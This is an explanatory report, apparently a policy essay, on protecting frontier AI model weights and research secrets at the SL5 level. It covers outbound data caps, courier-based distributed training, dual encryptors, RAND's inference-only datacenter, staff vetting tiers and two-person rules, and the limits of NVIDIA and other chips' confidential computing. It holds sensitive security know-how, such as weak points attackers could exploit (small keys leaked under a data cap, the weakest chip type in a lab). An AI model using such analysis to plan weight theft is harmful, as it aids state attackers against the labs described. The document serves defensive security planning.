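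Even so, a cap of five replies at a time is very tight for a lab that wants AI to do most of its research, and such a lab would probably choose something closer to 32 kilobytes per second. The lab would then be relying on a thief not wanting the model after a year. That may be reasonable if the thief is a commercial rival, since the model will have fallen behind by then. It's less reassuring if the model can help build weapons, because an old model can still do that.

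Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use the capacity better. The lab can delete the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. If that reasoning makes up nine tenths of the output, the same capacity can carry ten times as many answers. The enclave can also send out summaries of results instead of raw data, or the covered model can write only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to turn into code.

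A lab can also put entire data-intensive systems inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. This conflicts with the rule that an enclave should contain only the software it needs, since each addition gives an attacker one more program to exploit.

### Training spread over several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place may want to train a model across several sites. In ordinary distributed training, each site processes its own share of the data and computes a small correction for every weight. The sites then average their corrections, apply the result and start the next step. The full set of corrections, called the gradient, has one number per weight, so it's about as big as the model. For our trillion-weight model, the sites would need to exchange around a terabyte per step, and a step may take only seconds.

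Under the SL5 draft, enclaves at different sites can't have a direct network connection, and anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which in practice means couriers carrying drives. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes in ten hours moves nearly 3 gigabytes per second on average, about 700 times as much as a 4-megabyte-per-second link. But because the data takes ten hours to arrive, sites that used to average their corrections every ten seconds would do so perhaps once a day, or 8,640 times less often.

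Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule, or may need methods very different from today's. Their one, speculative example uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Each site would train on its own attempts for a day, and couriers would then carry the gradients between sites. This is more plausible than splitting up ordinary training because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which requires no contact with other sites. The sites' copies of the model would still diverge during the day, and nobody has shown how much that would harm a frontier model.

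Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that network limits would make training a frontier model at least 350 times less efficient, even with methods designed for scattered machines. Lucid is a vendor assessing its own design, which restricts the network to obstruct training. A lab with unrestricted connections inside each enclave would train models much more efficiently.

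The drives also bring new risks. A spy who secretly copies an encrypted drive in transit needs only the 32-byte key to read the whole model. The key is small enough to send out under the cap on outbound traffic, which would otherwise have protected the model for decades. The keys therefore have to stay in hardware that no ordinary program can read. A drive can also carry an attack into the datacenter, as the USB stick at Natanz did, because it contains a small computer that someone can tamper with in transit.

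Many labs will find it simplest to train covered models at one site. They then need a very large power supply inside a single set of shielded walls, and a saboteur who damages that site stops the whole training run.

### Cables and encryptors between sites

Sites that can't exchange weights over a network still need to exchange code, results and messages. Thiergart and colleagues propose two ways to protect this traffic.

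Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to run through a protected distribution system, with hardened pipes around the cable and alarms that detect tampering. The usual rules for SCIFs require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft also requires it for encrypted traffic. If an attacker has found a way to break the encryption, they still have to reach the cable. This protection is only practical over short distances, such as between buildings on one campus, so a long link depends almost entirely on encryption.

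A device called an inline network encryptor sits where the cable leaves the site and encrypts everything that goes out. A matching device at the other end decrypts it. The SL5 draft requires at least two encryptors in a row at each connection, from different makers, with the second encrypting the output of the first. A backdoor in the outer device then exposes only data that the inner one has already encrypted, and the outer device encrypts anything leaked through a backdoor in the inner one.

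The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two" and applies it when US agencies protect classified data with commercial products. It works only if the two boxes don't share a flaw. The SL5 draft asks for different manufacturers, but two manufacturers can use the same chip or software, so a careful lab would check the components of both.

An encryptor should also fail closed, meaning that it stops all traffic when it breaks. If a link has two encryptors at each end, a failure in any of the four cuts the link. If each works 99.9% of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. Spare encryptors in parallel would help, but Thiergart and colleagues still list how to arrange them as an open question.

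The encryption devices a lab can buy freely meet a public standard, FIPS 140-3. The SL5 draft requires at least Level 3, the second highest of four levels, which requires a device to resist attempts to open it and reach the keys. An independent laboratory tests each device before it is certified, so a lab doesn't have to rely on the maker's claims. However, *AI Security Priorities* notes that the standard wasn't explicitly designed with state attackers in mind.

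The NSA's own Type 1 certification is a higher standard. The agency can draw on classified knowledge of how states break encryption, which no commercial laboratory has. An AI lab without a government contract can't get Type 1 devices and must use two commercial ones instead. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether that's enough for SL5, and they also ask whether any long-distance link can be made safe against the most capable states.

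How much this matters depends on what the lab wants to protect. Bulk copies of the weights don't travel over these links, so a broken encryptor would mainly expose research, code and the model's answers. It could also give an attacker a way into the SL5 network, but the cap around the enclave would still be in place. So commercial encryptors are probably acceptable for a lab that worries only about its weights. A lab that also wants to keep its research secret has a much stronger reason to ask the government for Type 1 devices, or to move its researchers to the datacenter and do without the link.

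### RAND's datacenter for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead describes an SL5 facility that only runs already-trained models ("inference") and gives up much of what makes an ordinary datacenter useful.

The design divides the facility into isolated partitions, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. Data moves between them through data diodes, devices that let it pass in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software can reverse the flow.

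Because a diode carries data in only one direction, the receiver can't confirm that a message arrived or ask for it again. The sender has to add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors. A model also has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs a path in and a path out. A diode on the outbound path stops an attacker from using that path to get in, but it doesn't stop weights from leaving disguised as answers. A lab could add a hardware cap on how much data leaves through the same line.

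RAND relies on formally verified protocols for traffic between partitions. A protocol sets the allowed form and order of messages. Engineers can test only some of the possible messages, but a formal proof covers all of them. For example, a proof could show that a component never forwards a malformed message, whatever an attacker sends it. The proof applies only to the properties the engineers wrote down, and only if the finished hardware matches the design. It wouldn't cover radio leaks or a chip that someone altered in the factory.

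Proofs become much harder as a system grows, which helps explain why RAND wants so few features. Its method is to design from the overall concept down to the circuits, leaving out whatever the purpose doesn't require. The software doesn't change, the system has few connections, and very few people may enter.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer, who works at RAND, and Young (2026) show how engineers might arrive at a design like this. Their slides from March describe very similar choices. They used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts from the losses the owner can't accept and only later considers particular attacks. They listed the steps an AI datacenter must perform, aggressively cut the unnecessary ones, and then worked out what each remaining controller must and must not do. The result was a special-purpose facility with no networking, restricted deliveries and very few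 people on site. Users would have to accept delays and downtime.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose datacenter has "limited upside". This conflicts with the SL5 draft, which adds controls to a network where researchers can still try new ideas. Their argument is persuasive for a facility used only to answer questions. It's harder to apply to research, because the work changes every week and nobody can remove the unnecessary steps.

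### Can anyone build it today?

RAND claims that such datacenters can be built today with proven technologies. RAND (2024) said that some of the measures it recommended against the most capable states weren't yet feasible. The two statements can be reconciled because diodes and formal proofs already existed in 2024, and the new design makes the problem smaller by excluding training, software changes and most connections.

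The individual parts of the claim are fairly well supported. Diodes are simple devices, and engineers have verified small protocols and circuits before. But RAND recommends that work begin on detailed design and prototypes, so "today" can only mean that construction needn't wait for an invention. Engineers would still have to show that the partitions, proofs and diodes work together in a full-size facility under attack by a competent adversary.

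The chips could be a bigger obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a related device that keeps the weights in a tamper-resistant case and can only run the model. It reports estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against state attackers needs another 18 months to four years of development, and it lists an inference-only accelerator as a project for someone to take on. If RAND's facility needs hardware like that, nobody can finish building the facility today. Strict control over who enters could replace some of the tamper resistance, so ordinary accelerators might be enough for a first site if the lab trusts the guards and the few people inside.

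RAND admits that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a slightly odd choice if the final design keeps the delays and interruptions that Comer and Young accept, because rescuers can't wait for the system to come back. Intelligence analysts who can wait an hour for an answer would be better first users.

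Fixed software also suits AI labs poorly because they replace their models often. Every new model has to come in through the restricted entrance, and the operator may have to recheck that the surrounding system works with it. A government agency might accept one new model a year, but that would be very slow for an AI lab.

The design also leaves the training site unprotected, and a thief would target the less secure copy of the model there. RAND's claim is therefore credible for a small pilot that runs a finished model for a few users who can tolerate delays, provided the lab also guards the training site.

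## The people: vetting staff, technicians and contractors

A datacenter where a lab trains models and does research needs many more people than one that only runs finished models, which can keep nearly everyone out. These people include administrators, guards, and technicians who replace failed parts every day. Someone also has to hold the signing keys, maintain the encryptors and install the cap on outbound data. If one of these people works for a foreign state, the attacker already has access from inside the facility.

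### Five Sensitivity Levels

Thiergart and colleagues give every position in the lab a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and to the systems that protect them. Ordinary office jobs are at the bottom, and weight custodians, who handle the weights directly, are at the top. The exact boundaries are in a separate document, so the jobs in the table are only plausible examples.

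| Level | Plausible example | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Recruiter | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Engineer on ordinary products | Much the same as SenL-1 | Much the same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Researcher who queries a covered model | Closer monitoring | Also reports foreign contacts, with limits on second jobs |
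| SenL-4 | Administrator of security systems | Also verified interviews with the employee and with references | Also dual authorization and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Weight custodian | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special custody rules and restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US security clearance questionnaire, which covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and crimes. The lab checks the private version against sources it can lawfully use, such as court records and former employers. Interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 can turn up things missing from the form. For instance, a former colleague might mention a business partner abroad.

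The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1, the lowest tier, and every 13 months at SenL-5, the highest. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring raises a concern. Even at SenL-5, more than a year passes between routine checks, so monitoring has to catch a custodian whom a foreign service recruits just after one. Monitoring covers behavior as well as computer use, because some insiders first show signs of trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want security staff to work with lawyers and HR, and to suspend a person's access when warning signs appear.

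Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this much monitoring is feasible under California's privacy and background-check laws or Illinois's biometric data law. California matters most because several leading labs are headquartered there. Staff may also object. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that clearance-style security would be a big change for AI companies and would probably severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

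### Pairs and escorts

Because private vetting will miss some people, the SL5 draft also limits what one person can do alone. Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. The NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with a high-level clearance, took many of its files.

Cryptography can enforce the rule by splitting a key. The key is a number, represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each custodian gets a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one custodian alone learns nothing about the key. The lab can give points to five custodians and still need only two of them, so work doesn't stop when somebody is ill.

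Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must stay with anyone else who enters, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, and the lab logs everything these visitors do.

This works for a server hall but hardly for the researchers' offices, which are also Red Zones. If 300 researchers work in one, the lab would have to vet them all as if they were weight custodians or escort them all day, even though none of them can open the weight files. A web version of the draft, which Thiergart and colleagues updated in June 2026, may offer a solution. In that version, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* requires vetting people with unescorted access to weight enclaves in proportion to that access. But the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, in the same version, keeps the stricter rule for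 all Red Zones. It would be more workable to limit the SenL-5 requirement to enclaves and the rooms that control them, with a lower tier for researchers' offices.

### Repairing a cluster of 100,000 GPUs

Technicians need frequent access because computer parts fail all the time. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have

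(419 / 54) × (100,000 / 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions per day.

Meta traced about 78% of its interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. At the same rate of failure, the larger cluster would have 37 of these a day, though some would clear up after a restart. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 of the 419 interruptions. If each of these led to a replacement, the larger cluster would need about 25 repairs a day. Meta needed significant manual intervention to get the training run going again only three times in the 54 days. That count doesn't include repairs to broken machines, which people still have to make after software moves the work to healthy ones.

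Suppose each repair takes two hours and an outside technician does the work with two SenL-5 holders present. For 25 repairs a day, the escorts would spend 100 hours a day in the hall. An employee who works 220 days a year and spends six hours of each shift inside averages about 3.6 hours there per calendar day. The lab would then need about 28 SenL-5 holders just for these repairs, or 41 if all 37 hardware problems required a visit. Repairs to pumps, cables, power supplies and network switches would add to the total. Newer accelerators may fail at a different rate, so the figure is only a rough guide.

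A few dozen salaries are a small expense for a cluster that costs billions of dollars. Finding the people will be harder than paying them, because they need to accept intrusive checks and travel rules for a job that is mostly watching someone else work. It would make more sense to train SenL-5 holders as technicians. Two of them could do the repair themselves, which takes as many vetted people as watching an outsider do it and keeps the outsider out of the hall. The lab could vet them to the same standard as custodians without giving them a share of any decryption key, since they wouldn't need one.

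The lab can also schedule repairs for the day shift, when the most experienced guards are on duty. Nine pairs could do a day's repairs in that shift. Waiting for it reduces computing power very little. If each server has eight GPUs, as Meta's did, 25 failed servers take 200 GPUs out of service, or 0.2% of the cluster. Failed drives would have to stay on site for destruction, even if the supplier wants them back under warranty, because they may still contain weights.

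A specialist from the chip maker will still have to visit occasionally. Thiergart and colleagues assign Sensitivity Levels to outside developers too, but a lab can't easily demand a full disclosure form from a specialist who visits twice a year and works for someone else. The practical solution is an escort who understands the repair well enough to notice anything odd the specialist does.

### What a government clearance adds

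A private lab can ask applicants the same questions the government does, but it can't check the answers against government files. Investigators for a US clearance can search FBI records and intelligence databases, which might show that a consultant the applicant met at a conference works for a foreign intelligence service. A private investigator would see only another business contact. Some agencies also use lie detectors, but their accuracy is disputed, and federal law prohibits most private employers from using them.

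Lying to the government is also riskier than lying to a lab. A deliberate false statement on an SF-86 is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who lies on a lab's own form will probably lose the job, but the lie alone will rarely lead to prison. The difference is smaller for theft, since stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years even if the secrets aren't classified.

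Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*), agencies also divide national security positions into three levels by how much damage the holder could do. The SL5 draft sorts them by access, which is easier for a lab to determine but can understate the danger of some jobs. For example, a person who schedules the guards may never have access to a covered model but could still leave a door unwatched.

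To get a security clearance, a person needs an employer or agency to sponsor them for work that involves classified information. Contractors may not have extra employees cleared just to have them available. Guarding a lab's model weights doesn't qualify as such work unless the government classifies the weights. A lab with one classified contract could get clearances for the staff on that contract, but not for the technicians in its commercial datacenter.

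Clearances also take time. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) puts a Secret clearance at several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence at six months to more than a year. AI may speed up the process. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) quotes an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most US background investigations, as saying that AI can cut parts of the vetting from "months to hours". A person still reviews the results. *Building AI Surge Capacity* also notes that the standards on drug use may disqualify or discourage people from places like Silicon Valley.

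### Clearing the company and its owners

The company also needs a facility clearance, which is mainly a decision that the company can be trusted with classified information and doesn't accredit a building. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for classified work, so a lab without such work can't get a facility clearance. The company's top executives and security officer also need personal clearances.

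The government then reviews the company's ownership under its rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, which are meant to stop a foreign investor from using its power over a company to get classified information. The company must declare any foreign holding of 5% or more and other foreign ties, such as debts and income. The usual remedies get stricter as the investor's power grows.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy |
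|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | The board formally excludes the investor from classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Cleared US directors oversee security under an agreement with the government |
| Controls the company | A stricter agreement, usually with limits on the most secret work, or cleared US citizens who cast the owner's votes |

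Several AI labs have raised large sums from investors in Asia and the Persian Gulf. Most of these stakes would probably not rule out a facility clearance, but a lab might have to change what its investors can see and who sits on its board. Negotiating these changes can take months.

An uncleared lab can adopt some of these measures voluntarily. For example, its investment contracts can bar directors appointed by foreign investors from seeing security plans and research secrets. The SL5 draft already includes NIST's advice to review suppliers for foreign ownership, and there is little reason to examine a supplier's shareholders more closely than the lab's own.

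### Can private vetting be enough?

Thiergart and colleagues call their tiers the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance program, and leave open whether that is enough for SL5. The argument that it isn't has five premises:

1. A top-priority state operation will try to place or recruit someone inside the lab.
2. That person's public records, finances and references will look clean.
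3. The evidence that could expose the person is mostly in government files.
4. A private lab has no lawful way to see those files.
5. The lab's other defenses can't contain an insider whom the vetting missed.

States will almost certainly try to use insiders. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing files about its AI chips and computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make him look present while he was in China. A badge record is weak evidence of where someone is, which is one reason the SL5 draft requires mantraps that check more than one credential.

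An agent whom a foreign service prepares for years is likely to have a clean record, but an employee who turns to spying later is much less likely to have one. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, paid cash for a house worth about half a million dollars, a purchase that a private investigator could have discovered. Ordinary checks of finances and behavior may therefore catch some employees who turn to spying, even though they would miss a good planted agent.

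Vetting people against government files is also less reliable than it seems. The CIA vetted Ames and gave him lie detector tests while he was spying, but still took nine years to catch him. Robert Hanssen spied on and off for more than two decades while working for the FBI, which was responsible for catching spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for about 16 years while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Snowden, Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira all had clearances and leaked large amounts of secret material, though none of them was a foreign agent.

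These cases show that a clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty, but government vetting may still work better than private vetting. Around four million people have been eligible for access to US classified information in recent years, and the known spies are a tiny fraction of them. Nobody knows how many would-be spies the process rejected or deterred, or how many spies remain undetected. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) sensibly counts thorough vetting as evidence that a lab is safe, while acknowledging that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

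Lawful access is lacking today, though a government could change that. Thiergart and colleagues mention classified contracts, information sharing and new legislation as possible routes. The SL5 Task Force now describes two paths for the highest tiers. In one, the government investigates and decides on each person. In the other, the lab applies the Sensitivity Levels itself, preferably with information from the government. Even a yes-or-no answer from an agency on each of a few dozen names would be valuable, and the agency wouldn't have to open its files to the lab.

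The premise about containment is the weakest, at least for weights. Suppose each of 50 SenL-5 holders has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a foreign agent. The chance that at least one is an agent is about 1 in 20, but the chance of two or more, enough for a corrupt pair, is only about 1 in 840. If government checks halved each person's risk, the chance of two or more would fall to about 1 in 3,300. Better vetting and the two-person rule therefore reinforce each other.

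The calculation assumes that agents are hired independently, which is too optimistic. A state that gets one agent hired may have that agent recommend the next, and a skilled insider may fool an honest partner. Rotating the pairs helps against both. The cap on outbound data limits what a corrupt pair can send out, as long as they can't replace the device that enforces it or carry a drive past the guards.

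A lab could plausibly protect its weights with private vetting if it had a small group of custodians, required them to work in pairs and used a hardware cap, although nobody has tested this against a state. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a lab needs the government's help to protect weights. It is much stronger for sabotage, because one technician with a few minutes alone can do lasting harm, and for research secrets, because a single person can give them away.

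### Foreign researchers

Security clearances are a poor fit for AI labs because only citizens can get them, and LawAI notes that a significant share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. In rare cases the government grants a noncitizen a limited authorization instead. A lab that required clearances for its most important work would have to exclude some of the people who do it.

Export rules can have the same effect even when no clearance is required. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as an export to that person's country, so controls on a model can restrict the developer's own foreign staff. The Commerce Department, which administers most of these rules, imposed controls on Anthropic by letter on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. Even a Secret clearance takes longer than those 18 days to get, so a lab that wants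 its foreign researchers to keep working through such an episode needs a credible vetting system beforehand.

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, propose risk-based vetting as an alternative to excluding foreign researchers, arguing that it would let American labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. A risk-based check would presumably compare a person's circumstances, such as undisclosed funding, ties to a foreign military or relatives whom a hostile government could threaten, with the access the job requires. A researcher with close family in a hostile state might be allowed to work on the SL5 network but not to enter a weight enclave.

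There is a good case against requiring staff to be American citizens. Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Snowden, Manning and Teixeira were all American citizens, so the rule would have stopped none of them. It would also push talented people toward foreign competitors, and they would take what they already know with them.

But foreign applicants are harder to check. A private investigator in San Francisco can't easily verify ten years of someone's life in another country, particularly if that country's government is the likely attacker and controls the records. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens and foreign offices as an unsolved problem. Risk-based vetting of foreign applicants therefore needs government information more than vetting citizens does, so the vetting help offered in a June 2026 presidential memorandum matters here.

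Discrimination law is another reason to involve the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that some clearance-style measures might be discriminatory if a private company imposed them without a government mandate. US law generally forbids employers to reject work-authorized applicants because of their national origin, or to reject many of them because of their citizenship status. There are exceptions where a law or a government contract requires such a restriction. A lab acting alone can ask every applicant about foreign ties, but it takes a legal risk if it bars one nationality from the datacenter.

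### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, much of which staff carry in their heads. It identifies 44 ways these insights can leak. The experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence gathering and other non-technical threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

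Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of algorithmic insights could do the same work with an eighth of the computing power.

The insights are also spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of researchers and executives. Suppose 1,000 people know an important method and each has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being a foreign agent as the custodians above. The chance that at least one is an agent is about 63%. Pairing can't help, because a person can repeat an idea without a colleague's approval. Loyal staff also leak insights through conference talks and casual conversation.

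Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle, which means dividing information so that few people know the whole method. One team might know how the lab prepares its training data while another knows the architecture. Dividing a method among ten groups of 100 people would reduce the chance that any given group contains an agent to about 10%, and an agent in one group would learn only part of the method.

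Strict compartments make it harder for researchers to build on each other's results and notice each other's mistakes. During the Manhattan Project, the US Army wanted such compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted that its scientists discuss their work with each other. Open discussion probably sped up the development of the bomb, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the British had vetted, give the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design. An AI lab in a close race faces the same choice, and may reasonably decide that slower research is a bigger danger than spying.

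Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting a lab's insights at the two highest levels would require government-standard vetting, shielded and compartmented workplaces, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They think this would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, and that some of it may be impossible without government help. They accept that a lab might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. A similar split would suit many labs that want SL5, because they could focus most of their effort on a few custodians and keep most researchers under ordinary corporate rules.

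A lab has little control over people who leave. Departing employees take their knowledge with them, and California, where many of them work, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar a person from joining a competitor. A lab can sue someone who uses its trade secrets at their next job, but it first has to find out, which is hard because the new employer's research is also secret.

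## The chips: security features only accelerator makers can add

A lab can encrypt a model's weights on disk and in transit, but the accelerators need them unencrypted, because computing on encrypted weights is far too slow for a large model. In an ordinary server, the host can read them too. The host is the rest of the machine, mainly a general-purpose processor (CPU) and an operating system, which load the data and start the programs. Anyone who controls the host, such as a dishonest administrator or a hacker, can copy the weights.

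Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect a covered model even if an attacker controls the host, taps the connections between chips or attacks the chip itself. A lab can't add most of the necessary features to a chip it has already bought.

### From the disk to the accelerator and back

Suppose a disk in the enclave holds encrypted weights, and a separate key server holds the key. Before releasing the key, the server must verify that the recipient is a genuine accelerator. The accelerator therefore needs a root of trust, a small isolated circuit on which the rest of the chip's security depends. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into this circuit, usually by blowing microscopic fuses. The host can't read the secret.

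When the chip starts, the root of trust checks the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, and rejects any version that the manufacturer hasn't signed. It also records a fingerprint of the firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit.

In attestation, the key server sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its secret to sign that number together with its fingerprints. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer. The server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprints against a list of approved ones. It sends the key only after both checks pass, encrypted so that only this chip can decrypt it.

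The encrypted weights travel through the host, which can copy them but can't read them. The accelerator blocks the host from part of its own memory and then decrypts the weights there. It encrypts the model's answers before it restores the host's access. The accelerator has to control this block because an attacker who controls the host would otherwise switch it off.

A large model runs on many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results. They have to check each other's identity and encrypt everything they send, and this takes dedicated circuits. Each of NVIDIA's new Rubin GPUs can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with its neighbors. A CPU core can encrypt very roughly 5 gigabytes per second, so encrypting this traffic in software would take about 700 cores per GPU.

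During computation, the weights are readable in the accelerator's memory and computing cores. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for the memory, the cores and the root of trust. For example, the chip might erase its keys if it detects that someone has opened its case.

The accelerator should run only signed code, including its firmware and the many small programs that do the arithmetic.

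A lab can check some of this itself. The SL5 draft tells buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to see whether the host is blocked from reading the protected memory and whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can show that a feature works as described but can't rule out a hidden way around it.

### What NVIDIA's chips provide

NVIDIA already sells part of this as confidential computing, which means protecting data from the machine's operator during processing. Thiergart and colleagues found that it falls short of SL5. On Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, memory isolation and code verification both depend on a protected CPU. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

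NVIDIA's documents largely confirm this. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that a buyer needs an Intel or AMD CPU with special security features. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, whose memory even the server's operator can't read. NVIDIA's driver runs inside this virtual machine, exchanges keys with the GPU and starts programs only after the GPU has passed attestation. So if an attacker breaks the CPU's protection, the GPU will accept commands from a driver that the attacker controls.

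The GPU still has useful defenses. It encrypts all data that enters or leaves, and both ends count the messages so that nobody can replay an old one. It also disables its debugging port, hides the performance counters that might reveal what it's computing, and limits the server's remote-management chip to basic health data. When a customer uses eight GPUs together, Blackwell encrypts the links between them, but Hopper, the previous generation, doesn't.

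Nertney and Mandakolathur are more precise about physical attacks than the SL5 draft. They promise protection against "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that reads the data passing between CPU and GPU, but not against "sophisticated" ones. Protection against basic attacks makes little difference at SL5, where the attacker may have $1 billion to spend.

Features can also reach customers later than the white papers suggest. NVIDIA's release notes for August 2025, the same month as the white paper, list the Blackwell B200 only in a single-GPU configuration (NVIDIA, 2025). A B200 has less than 200 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights wouldn't fit. Later releases may have added multi-GPU support, but a lab should check which configurations are supported by the version it will install.

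NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs that NVIDIA says is in full production. NVIDIA also says the whole rack forms one protected environment, with encrypted links between CPUs and GPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, about 21 terabytes for the rack, so the trillion-weight model fits easily. Attestation works without an outside connection, which is necessary on an isolated SL5 network.

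| What SL5 asks for | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | Yes | Yes, even on an isolated network |
| Memory that the host can't read | Only with a protected Intel or AMD CPU | Together with NVIDIA's own protected CPU |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | Yes, for up to eight GPUs | Yes, for all 72 GPUs in the rack |
| Signed code only | Signed firmware; other code depends on the CPU | Attestation covers the firmware and the running workload |
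| Tamper protection | Basic physical attacks only | Not among the security features NVIDIA lists |

Vera Rubin has much better encryption than Blackwell, but its GPU still depends on the CPU for security. NVIDIA combines the CPU and GPU into a single trusted unit, while the SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that can protect itself from the CPU. A lab that buys Vera Rubin has to trust NVIDIA for both parts, instead of trusting Intel or AMD for the CPU.

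The protected environment also ends at the rack. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 racks, and traffic between racks would need separate encryption, for instance in the network cards.

NVIDIA says that many of today's largest AI deployments run on its Blackwell NVL72 racks. These older racks use the Grace CPU, which doesn't support confidential computing, according to NVIDIA's comparison. A software update presumably can't add it, so many of the accelerators that labs already own will never meet the SL5 draft's requirements.

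Speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA reports that confidential computing on Blackwell causes minimal slowdown over a range of workloads. But NVIDIA ran the test itself, and the test covered running one finished model, not training.

Outsiders can check few of NVIDIA's security claims. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered and incomplete information. The only open-source component was the kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. The paper offers only informed guesses about some of the inaccessible parts. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or radio emissions, and that secret designs make this hard to study. A large customer might get the design documents under a confidentiality agreement, but it would still need specialists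 who can find flaws in the design.

### AMD, Amazon and Google

The other big chip makers don't offer an obvious way to avoid depending on a protected CPU. *AI Security Priorities* lists AMD's MI300 with SEV-SNP, and Amazon's Nitro and Trainium, among the hardware already available for confidential computing. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's CPUs, and one of those that NVIDIA's GPUs rely on. On that description, a lab that switches from NVIDIA to AMD would still need a protected CPU.

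Amazon manages its servers with Nitro, a set of custom chips that the company says gives its staff no way to access a customer's data. A lab that uses Nitro and Trainium, Amazon's accelerator, has to trust Amazon's hardware and firmware, which may be reasonable for a business customer. At SL5, the lab would also want to know how well Nitro resists attacks by a state with physical access to it.

Google's accelerators, called TPUs, don't yet support confidential computing, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1. Google announced in November 2025 that it runs a private AI service on TPUs inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Both claims can be true if Google uses the protection for its own service but doesn't offer it to customers who rent TPUs.

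elsiejang1 also points out that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that OpenAI has made deals with AMD and Broadcom to supplement its NVIDIA chips. A thief needs to defeat only the weakest of them. A lab would do better to run its covered models on one well-understood type of chip and use the others for everything else. The drawback is that it then can't threaten its supplier with taking this work to a competitor.

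### Breaking the protection for under $1,000

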